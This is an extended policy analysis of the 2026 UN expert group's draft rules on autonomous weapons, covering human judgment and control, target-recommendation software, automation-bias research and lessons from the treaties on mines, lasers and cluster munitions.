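The chair's reading contains no exception for defensive weapons. A navy would like one for the guns that protect its ships from missiles. Italy suggested leaving such exceptions to future negotiations, and the paragraph allows this.

An exemption for "defensive systems" would be too broad, because governments describe most of their weapons as defensive. It could cover a sentry gun that defends a border by shooting people. A safer rule would exempt a weapon only while it fires at incoming missiles, shells or other munitions. Aircraft could still be misidentified as missiles, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Some defensive guns also have other uses, such as later versions of the Phalanx, which can fire at small boats with people aboard.

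Negotiators could instead keep these guns within the characterization and write rules that the guns can meet. The ICRC has proposed limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which would still allow a ship's gun to destroy missiles, so the navy would lose no protection. It would have to complete paperwork, testing and reviews, but a careful navy already does this. The ICRC regards the characterization as the foundation for every later provision and urged states not to reduce its scope. An early exemption would weaken that foundation for little military benefit, although it might persuade reluctant navies to accept the other rules.

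### Six cases

The answers below apply the chair's reading of September 2026. They are not rulings by the expert group.

| Weapon or system | Who chooses the target | Inside the characterization? | Where the answer is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence gun, firing automatically | The gun, among approaching objects that fit its criteria | Yes | Negotiators could exempt missile defence later |
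| Naval mine that detects ships by sound or magnetism | The mine | Probably | Some mines barely identify anything, and older law already covers some of them |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | The munition, from stored radar types | Yes | A "designed to kill people" test would exclude it |
| Drone that homes on a target its pilot picked | The pilot | No, for that attack | The drone may also have an autonomous mode, or search for a long time |
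| The same drone, sent to find any tank | The drone | Yes | A government could still call "any tank" a specific group |
| Software that only recommends targets | The officer who approves the strike | No | A hurried approval may not be a real choice |

If a sailor is watching the ship's gun, ready to switch it off, that does not change whether the rules would cover it, because merely watching is not intervening in identifying, selecting or engaging the target.

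The naval mine is the least clearly covered of the six weapons. An old contact mine explodes when a hull touches it and cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, so a government could argue that the mine doesn't identify or select anything. But the ICRC would call it a crude autonomous weapon. More advanced mines fit the wording better. The Captor, an American mine from the Cold War, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a suitable target.

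China told the experts that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time and that international law already regulates. This argument has some force for naval contact mines, which have had their own treaty since 1907. It is weaker for a mine with modern recognition software. The CCW's amended mine protocol does not cover such a mine, because it excludes anti-ship mines at sea.

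The two drone cases show why negotiators spent so much time on the phrase "specific group". Both drones have the same airframe, camera and warhead. In one case the pilot has seen the tank and decided to destroy it, while in the other the drone's software classifies something as a tank, perhaps an hour after launch and in a street the pilot never saw.

### Software that recommends targets

A commander's staff may use software that combines satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence to propose places or people to strike. The software can perform almost all of the first two critical functions, identifying and selecting targets, but it doesn't engage them. A person approves the target and a separate weapon attacks it, so the characterization does not apply.

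Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 that the US military was relying on AI as a key tool to speed up operations in Iran. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited the article when it urged governments to launch negotiations. If American officers used software to suggest targets but chose each one themselves, rules based on paragraph 25 would not have covered that software, however many strikes it helped to plan. The rules would have applied only if a weapon connected to the software could select and attack targets without anyone's approval.

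Campaigners also cite a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools to help analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, their approval kept Lavender outside the characterization even though it involved very little judgment.

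The best argument for covering software that recommends targets to a human operator is that the people it marks face much the same danger as the targets of an autonomous weapon, since the machine supplies the reasons for the attack in both cases. If the rules left this software out, a government could evade them by adding a button to an autonomous weapon and telling an operator to keep pressing it. One faulty assumption in the software can also produce hundreds of mistaken recommendations before anybody investigates the first.

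The December 2025 draft asked states to prevent "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. Much of the harm from this bias occurs when people have to approve what software proposes, and the draft does not cover most software of that kind.

The arguments for leaving the software out are also substantial. Armies use software to plot maps, translate calls, rank intelligence reports and predict how far a blast will spread, all of which influences the choice of targets. A rule covering every such tool would be hard to write and harder to apply, and it would increase India's fears for civilian technology. An officer can also reject a recommendation, and remains legally responsible for accepting one. Including the software would probably reduce support for the talks, since several governments already find the present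 characterization too broad.

Voluntary documents such as the American-led declaration of 2023 cover these tools but are not binding. Negotiators could close the most serious part of the gap, without regulating every database, by defining when a person has really determined a target. If an operator lacked the time or information to reject a suggestion, the software and the weapon it directs would count as one autonomous system. Ordinary intelligence tools would stay outside the rules. But governments would have to agree on how much a person must know, and how long they must have to think, before an approval counts as a decision.

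## What people must decide before, during and after the handoff

The experts' drafts list tasks, most fully in the December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS, but none sets a minimum time for a decision or specifies how much a commander has to know. In chronological order, the tasks form a procedure for handing authority to a machine and accounting for what it does. Apart from a few outright bans, the wording is firmest for the last tasks. States "should" take most of the steps before and during an attack, but they "must" have ways to investigate possible violations afterwards.

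### Before launch

Lawyers first review the weapon, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires of many states. Under the December text, they should also review any modification that significantly changes the weapon's targeting or expected effects. Adding a new radar type to a radar-hunting munition's library would probably count. For a weapon that recognises targets through machine learning, each round of retraining might count. The commander must know which conditions the review covered, because lawyers who cleared a munition only for open country have not examined its use over a port.

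States should then test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and everyone responsible in the chain of command. A trained commander should be able to explain what the munition does if a radar stops transmitting during the dive, and how often it picked the wrong object in tests.

Before each attack, a person must assess whether it would be lawful. The United States wanted to rewrite much of the list but agreed with the core of this step. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, the US delegate says the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm.

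The commander also sets limits, and the December text names four kinds:

- Type of target: The commander chooses which sensor signals can trigger an attack, and has to ask what else produces them. The text would also restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC cites this clause as a limit to objects that are military by nature.
- Area: The commander needs to know who and what is inside the boundary, not only near the expected target.
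- Duration: The commander has to judge how long that knowledge will stay accurate.
- Number of engagements: The commander decides how many times the weapon may strike before it needs new approval.

Each state can decide how tight these limits are. The ICRC's representative pointed out on 1 September that the draft set no maximum area or time, so a commander who confined a weapon to an area as large as a province would still have set a limit. China nevertheless found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. The American delegate thought it too weak to write that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because the rules on attacks oblige them to do so as necessary.

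By then the chair had removed the reference to the number of engagements from his proposal. Denmark welcomed this, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered it, but argued that requiring new approval after a set number of strikes was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. A munition with one warhead meets such a limit automatically, so the limit matters more for a sentry gun or for forty munitions launched together.

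### During the search

Once the weapon is searching, the December text would bar it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. A munition that finds no radar in its search area, for example, would not be allowed to widen that area by itself. The commander therefore has to know before launch which settings the software can alter.

Delegations disagreed about which changes need a person's approval and who should give it. Belgium noticed that the September draft let any human authorise a change. A weapon could therefore propose a new mission, and an employee of its manufacturer could approve it from an office. Belgium wanted the approval to come from someone operating the weapon. Israel would forbid only changes that violated IHL, so the software could revise its mission in any lawful way.

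According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey accepted the clause on the understanding that a weapon may still act by itself within parameters that a person authorised earlier, including for navigation and self-protection. Turkey did not say what self-protection includes. The term could cover a ground robot that shoots at people who approach it as well as a munition that swerves to avoid a missile.

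Under the December text, people should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon should have a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a munition with no data link can comply if it destroys itself when its search ends. This protects civilians from an unexploded warhead left in a field, but the commander still can't call off the dive if an ambulance parks beside the radar.

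The United States objected to the word "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It instead proposed wording from the CCW's mine protocol, under which people would neutralise the weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible. The second proposal would address the ambulance case, but an army could still choose a munition without a data link and then say that cancelling was not feasible.

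Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway read Ireland's words more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a new judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. It cited the duty of constant care to spare civilians, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

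Norway's reading answers Singapore's objection because it allows tighter limits before launch to make up for an operator's inability to intervene afterward. When a ship's gun destroys a missile in three seconds, very little changes around the ship, so the judgment a sailor made when switching the gun on still holds. A great deal can change around a radar over nine hours, but a commander who cannot recall a munition can still comply by shortening its flight and shrinking its area until an important change is unlikely.

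### After the strike

Under the December text, states must hold individuals accountable, prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. For a commander, this means keeping the mission file, recording who approved what, and reporting a strike on the wrong object even if nobody outside the unit knows about it.

An investigator needs to find out why the weapon attacked, but a munition that explodes on impact destroys its sensor record unless it transmitted the data first. The investigator may then have only a crater and the list of targets loaded before launch. These can show that the munition hit a harbour radar, but not whether the software mistook the radar's signal for a military one or someone put the wrong type of radar on the list. In the first case the fault probably lies in the design or testing, and in the second it lies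 with whoever prepared the mission.

Because the investigation would be "internal", an armed force would investigate itself, and the December text does not oblige it to show the findings to the victims or to other states.

### A sample authorisation

Suppose an enemy unit keeps moving an air-defence radar around thinly populated hills. An officer wants to send a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch. The order below is invented but follows the December clauses.

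| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Weapon | One anti-radar munition, with the software version that the legal review cleared for open country |
| Targets | Radar types A and B, which only enemy air-defence units use. Leave out type C, because the civilian airport has one |
| Area | A box 6 kilometres by 4 in the northern hills |
| Time | 04:00 to 04:40 |
| Engagements | One |
| Expected civilian harm | None. Last night's images show two farmhouses in the box, both empty |
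| Cancel the launch if | Anyone returns to the farmhouses, or the latest images are more than two hours old |
| Changes in flight | The munition may choose its route within the box. It may not extend the area, the time or the list of targets |
| If it finds no target | It flies to the disused quarry inside the box and destroys itself there |
| Afterwards | The intelligence officer checks the point of impact by noon and reports any strike on another object |
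| Responsible | Name and rank of the approving officer |

The officer has approved an attack on any type A or type B radar that transmits within a 24-square-kilometre area during a 40-minute period. The time limit is short because the officer cannot correct a mistake after 04:00. Another officer could complete the same form by writing "northern sector" and "until further notice", but would have decided very little.

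### Why the size of the box matters

Software that rarely makes mistakes will still make some if it examines enough objects. Suppose a hypothetical munition wrongly matches 0.1% of the civilian objects it scans, and each match is independent of the others. If *p* is the false-match rate and *n* is the number of civilian objects scanned, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Civilian objects scanned | Chance of a false match at 0.1% | Chance at 1% |
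|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The commander needs an estimate of how many civilian objects the weapon will examine, which depends on the location and duration of the search as well as its area. If civilian objects are spread evenly, halving an area that contains 200 of them cuts the risk from 18% to 9.5%. But they are seldom spread evenly, so moving the search area away from a harbour full of ships' navigation radars could reduce the risk far more than halving its size would. Duration matters because ships keep arriving. If 100 are in the harbour at the start and 50 more sail in each hour, the weapon will have scanned 200 after two hours. A treaty that capped only the search area would therefore be a poor safeguard.

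Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes one model of harbour radar for a military radar, it may do so every time it detects that model, and a weapon searching an area with twenty of them would then almost certainly misidentify at least one. The error rate is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials with no false matches, in conditions like those of the attack. Few armies will have run that many realistic trials for snow, heavy jamming and a crowded port.

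A limit on the number of engagements stops a weapon with plenty of ammunition from repeating a mistake, but it does not change the chance of the first one.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the rule on weapon reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. Campaigners still use the phrase, but the group has never thought it was enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records Article 36 calling such terms an "overarching shorthand" that more specific obligations must give substance to.

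The expert group's wording has weakened in stages. According to Digital Watch, the chair's draft of November 2024 would have banned weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the text no longer included this ban. Instead, states needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with the law, and they "should" ensure it through the measures described above. In March 2026, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States rejected "human control" altogether and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". The report that the experts adopted in September uses the phrase "control and human judgment".

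The new order, "control and human judgment", applies "human" only to the second noun, whereas in "human judgement and control" it can apply to both. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged the experts to attach "human" to both words. Pakistan warned on 1 September that "control" without the adjective might suggest that a machine could control itself. Its delegate said that people set the area and the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and that nobody else would do these things.

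Israel had a different objection to the old phrase, "human judgment and control". It thought that treating the phrase as a single concept invited people to conclude that someone must control the weapon continuously. Israel wanted to allow for judgment that people exercise earlier, when they design the weapon, choose its settings and plan the mission. Britain also preferred the new word order. It argued that control includes technical and organisational measures as well as human ones, but that judgment has to remain human.

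China is hard to classify as a supporter or an opponent of human control. It called human control a core element, regarded judgment as part of that control, and supported a return to the old wording, but it also wanted to delete most of the specific limits that would give "human control" a concrete meaning.

Under the chair's draft of 1 September, people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy this condition with one assessment before launch, whatever the weapon did afterwards. Israel, by contrast, feared that the condition would require a human determination for each use. Sri Lanka thought "indirectly" was a loophole that could reduce control to programming before the mission, and Nigeria wanted to exclude nominal control.

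Pakistan also objected to the American offer of "care" because care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. An officer who diligently studies every report about a weapon has taken care, but if nobody can adequately limit the weapon, the officer still cannot keep its effects within the law.

The two sides are closer than the dispute over word order suggests. Norway and Pakistan accept that human control need not be constant or direct. The ICRC told the experts that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Denmark said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but that complying with it always takes some human involvement.

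States and the ICRC still disagree about whether the measures are duties. The ICRC considers all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Australia, Canada and Israel see them as tools from which a state chooses what the circumstances require. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped the experts reach agreement, but it leaves unclear whether a commander must observe a limit when it is inconvenient.

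### What the experts cut in September

The adopted report kept the outline of the procedure and removed a good deal of its content.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | No reference |
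| Ethics | People assess legal duties with due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, buying or passing on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No such paragraph |
| Relevant law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrower |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not listed; the July 2026 draft added them | No reference |
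| Understanding the weapon | States ensure that people understand its abilities, limits and effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Banned from use | Restrictions remain |
| Legal review | States should conduct it | Remains, though Turkey ties it to each state's own obligations |
| Changes to the mission | None of significance without a person | Remains, with Turkey's reading on record |
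| Accountability | Individuals and states remain responsible | Remains |

Human Rights Watch lists most of these losses. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland had said two days earlier that the practical measures had shrunk "perhaps already too much".

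Without the references to design and development, the text gives engineers much less guidance. A company could spend years on a weapon that no commander could lawfully use. By the time lawyers object, the government may be reluctant to write off the money. Legal reviews reduce this risk if they start early, but not every state accepts a duty to conduct them.

The loss of reliability is harder to defend than the loss of explainability, because testers can measure reliability. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed concepts in IHL or as having a shared meaning. This is a reasonable complaint about "explainable", which can mean anything from a printed log to a full account of how a neural network reached its result. Explainability is also a poor guide to safety. A pressure mine is easy to explain, but it cannot tell a soldier from a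 child. The loss of traceability mainly hurts those who investigate a strike afterward.

The chair said that states cannot easily ensure that someone understands a weapon, so he amended the text to ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". A detailed manual might meet the new standard even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read it.

The final version may narrow the law less than Human Rights Watch fears. Human Rights Watch says it covers only international humanitarian law (IHL), but the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict" when presenting the report a week later, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway took it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Neither version covers police operations in peacetime.

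### Whether supervision works

The procedure relies on people to notice when a machine is wrong. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-documented combat test of that assumption, and the people involved did not catch the error in either case.

On 23 March a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and should have been much tighter, based on the threat from Iraq. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft and lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the surrounding airspace.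 The crew had also trained more to recognise generic threats than to spot false alarms.

Ten days later a Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had by then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the officer had not meant to order an attack.

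The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that operators had learned to trust the Patriot's software and that the system operated largely automatically. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also compared the roughly 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with the nine attacks by Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one, which made even a very low error rate dangerous. In the Tornado's case, a narrower target profile might have helped more than another person at the screen.

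Experiments on automation bias suggest why operators accept such errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, with or without advice. The advice came from a human analyst for some participants and an AI system for others, and the researchers varied how well tested each was said to be.

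In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Short training courses might therefore lead sceptical operators to trust AI too much. But Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned only the advice, so participants who knew more about AI may also have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger.

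In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues found that people changed their minds in most cases when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random. Participants briefly saw images that marked people as enemies or civilians, then classified one image from memory and decided whether a drone should fire a missile. The robot gave its advice, and participants could change their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Real targeting software should be much better than random, so deferring to it would often help, but the participants deferred without any evidence that the robot was good at the task.

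Adding a person to a good machine can also make the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resembled war. If the pattern holds in war, human approval will improve accuracy most where software is weak, as in telling fighters from civilians, and least where software is strong, as in tracking missiles.

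### When an approval decides nothing

A person can formally approve an attack without having a real chance to judge it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, and the law treats the decision as theirs. But they had a minute to decide, they couldn't see the wider situation, and their screen showed the aircraft as an incoming missile. It is hard to say what would have led a conscientious crew to refuse. The officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of the Lavender system's suggestions were in a similar position. At that rate, one officer could review 180 people in an hour.

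Someone who approves a strike makes a real decision only if they could reasonably have refused. They need time to think, some evidence besides the machine's own conclusion, and permission to refuse without having to justify every delay to a superior. A camera image may be enough evidence to identify a tank in a field, but if software has linked a man to a militia through his phone records, an image of him may not show whether he belongs to it.

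By this standard, an approval given well before the strike can involve more judgment than one given at the last moment. The officer who studied the northern hills, left out the airport's radar type and checked the farmhouses made several decisions that could have gone the other way. This supports the American and Israeli view that people don't have to exercise judgment at the moment of firing. It does so only when the area is small, the flight is short and the targets look like nothing else.

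An army could check whether its operators examine targets before approving them by planting false targets during exercises and recording how many they approve. Counting refusals would not be enough, because an operator who accepts 99% of suggestions may simply have excellent software. Airport security uses a similar test, in which X-ray machines sometimes add a fictitious gun or bomb to the image of a real bag to check whether the screener notices. If operators approve most of the false targets, the approval step does not protect anyone, and commanders should treat the weapon as unsupervised.

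It would also be unfair to blame the operator alone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. A commander who sets a pace of 180 approvals an hour has made the important decision, and an investigation should start with that decision. The December text would have states prevent automation bias "as much as possible" but sets no test of whether they have succeeded, and negotiators could use planted targets as that test.

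## What earlier weapons agreements show

Weapons that fire without a person operating them are much older than software that recognises radars, and governments have tried to limit several of them by treaty. Some treaties ban a weapon, while others limit how long it may stay dangerous or what its users may attack. Armed forces followed some of these rules and abandoned others within weeks of going to war.

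### A sea mine's first hour

Many contact mines broke loose and drifted during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and they kept sinking civilian boats after the fighting ended. Governments responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. Its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, says it was impossible to forbid these mines and aims to restrict them instead.

The convention's firmest rule limits how long a drifting mine may remain dangerous, because the crew of a minelayer cannot know which ship will hit it. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine must do so as soon as it breaks loose.

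The other rules are looser. Governments agreed to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and to announce danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". Navies with older mines had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could still lay them there by claiming a second purpose.

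The convention seldom bound navies, so it is hard to say how well they obeyed it. It applies only if every country in a war has joined. Russia, which fought in the First World War from the start, is missing from the signatories listed in the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). A legal history of the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. Navies laid hundreds of thousands of mines in the two world wars.

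The convention's wording also became outdated. It covers only mines that explode on contact, and by the end of 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines that a ship could set off without touching them. The broader duty to protect peaceful shipping lasted longer. In 1986 the International Court of Justice drew on the principles behind the 1907 convention when it found that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters without warning anyone. A rule for autonomous weapons that named one kind of sensor or software could become outdated as the contact-mine wording did.

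### A thousand scattered mines

The CCW's original 1980 mine protocol required armies to keep mines away from civilians, mainly by recording and marking minefields. Many did not, and some laid mines deliberately to hurt civilians. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call such rules "a miserable failure". In May 1996 states rewrote the protocol and added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, because soldiers cannot easily fence a minefield delivered by rocket.

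The Technical Annex to the amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) requires each scattered mine to have two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine. If the first fails, the second disables the mine, for example when a battery runs flat.

| Time after landing | Limit | Of 1,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | No more than 10% may have failed to self-destruct | At most 100 remain |
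| 120 days | No more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine | At most 1 still works |

If 100 of 1,000 mines survive the first month, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them by the 120th day, so that no more than one in a thousand remains active. The back-up can therefore fail in no more than 1% of cases. A manufacturer whose self-destruct mechanism failed only 1% of the time could use a back-up that failed up to 10% of the time and still comply.

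The limits leave a good deal of danger. As many as 100 of the 1,000 mines could stay live well into the fourth month. The annex's percentages cover only activated mines, so they exclude any that never armed. A mine with a flat battery still contains explosive, and clearance teams have to treat it as live. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Governments could also delay meeting the limits for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

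The amended protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. The parties' annual reports can cover their steps to meet the technical requirements, but the protocol gives no inspector the right to test a mine. Testing would also be expensive, because confirming the 120-day limit would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as it would for a 0.1% rate of false matches. The failure rates of mines in service are therefore much less certain than the limits the protocol sets.

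Russia accepted the protocol in 2005. Its forces have since modified commercial quadcopters to scatter anti-personnel mines in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). A mine that meets every limit in the annex can still kill someone on the day it lands, so the limits mainly protect people who return to a battlefield months later and do much less for residents who stay during the fighting.

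Negotiators could still borrow the method for autonomous weapons. For instance, an annex could require that no more than one munition in a thousand keep searching after its authorised time runs out. Engineers can design and test for such a limit. The experts' September 2026 report contains no such figure and no longer mentions reliability.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. China and the United States were among the countries developing them. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts on these weapons. It later told governments that such a laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and was about to go into large-scale production. Its publicity used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, as Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*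 recounts.

The parties adopted Protocol IV in October 1995. It forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if those lasers also have other uses in combat. Armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Japan wanted to protect those uses, and the United States would join only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. The protocol allows these uses, even if a range-finder accidentally blinds someone. It also allows dazzlers, which blind people temporarily.

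Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that an army may use a laser to burn an enemy soldier to death but may not use one designed to blind him, which is a morally odd result.

Some states have not accepted the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 that even they had never used the weapons in war. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. It is hard to know how much the protocol contributed to this restraint, because armies had not used these lasers before 1995 either. But it probably had some effect, because the United States had invested in the technology and gave up its use.

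### Anti-personnel mines

The ban on anti-personnel mines began with people who treated mine victims and cleared mines. In 1991 an American veterans' foundation and Medico, a German aid group, agreed to campaign together, and the next year six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By the mid-1990s, mines were killing thousands of civilians and injuring tens of thousands, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

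Only 14 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines at the CCW's conference in 1995, and the amended protocol that followed still allowed them. In October 1996, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa and challenged them to negotiate a ban treaty within about a year. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The 1996 protocol had covered only mines "primarily designed" to do this, so a government could claim that a mine had another primary purpose. The Ottawa negotiators removed "primarily". In return for a simple ban, armies kept mines that a soldier sets off by hand and anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode when someone tampers with them.

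China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states that have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The treaty still changed what most armies own. Scharre and Lamberth report that states had destroyed or removed from their arsenals more than 53 million mines by 2022. The treaty also influenced the United States, which promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines except on the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration dropped that policy in January 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in June 2022. The United States nevertheless sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 the second Trump administration reversed earlier limits on their use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties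 Surge*.

Casualty figures are a limited measure of the mine ban treaty's effect. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But about half of the casualties were in two countries that never joined the treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria's total rose because civilians were returning home across land that armies had mined years earlier. Nobody knows how many mines the treaty's members would have laid without the ban, so its effect is hard to judge.

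### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground until someone steps on them or picks them up. Failure rates of 5% to 15% were common. Britain and the United States dropped about 380,000 of these small bombs during the 1999 war over Kosovo, so those rates would have left 19,000 to 57,000 unexploded.

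Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 was the immediate impetus for the campaign to ban them. The CCW's parties could not agree that year to negotiate a ban, so Norway started talks outside the CCW. In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo.

Like the mine treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions commits states "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, but its definition leaves out several munitions that closely resemble cluster bombs. One exception bears directly on the debate over autonomous weapons. It covers munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself electronically, and "is designed to detect and engage a single target object". Australia insisted on an exception that would cover the SMArt 155, a German-designed artillery shell.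 The shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall and fire at what they detect.

The Oslo negotiators thus treated a machine's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. A submunition that hits one tank endangers fewer civilians than hundreds of bomblets scattered across a field. This supports the American argument that autonomy can spare civilians, at least when the alternative is a weapon that cannot find targets. It does not show how the shell compares with a missile whose operator has chosen the tank.

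The convention also dealt with the problem of alliances, which Washington raised again in its November 2026 paper. Article 21 lets members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, as long as the members do not use them. Some campaigners disliked this provision, but it let most NATO countries join without leaving joint operations.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions restrained the states that joined it but did not stop others from using the weapon. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine all stayed out. By 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, no state that had signed the convention had used cluster munitions, and 29 had destroyed their whole stockpiles. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, none of them members, had used them. In July 2023 the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had also used its own.

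The large producers did consider a weaker rule, in a draft CCW protocol that states negotiated until November 2011. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones with certain safeguards. Some of the restrictions could have been delayed by up to 12 years. The United States argued that the protocol would remove many old weapons from the arsenals of countries that would never accept the Oslo text. About 50 states objected, mostly on the grounds that a new treaty permitting the weapon would undermine the one that banned it, and the talks failed.

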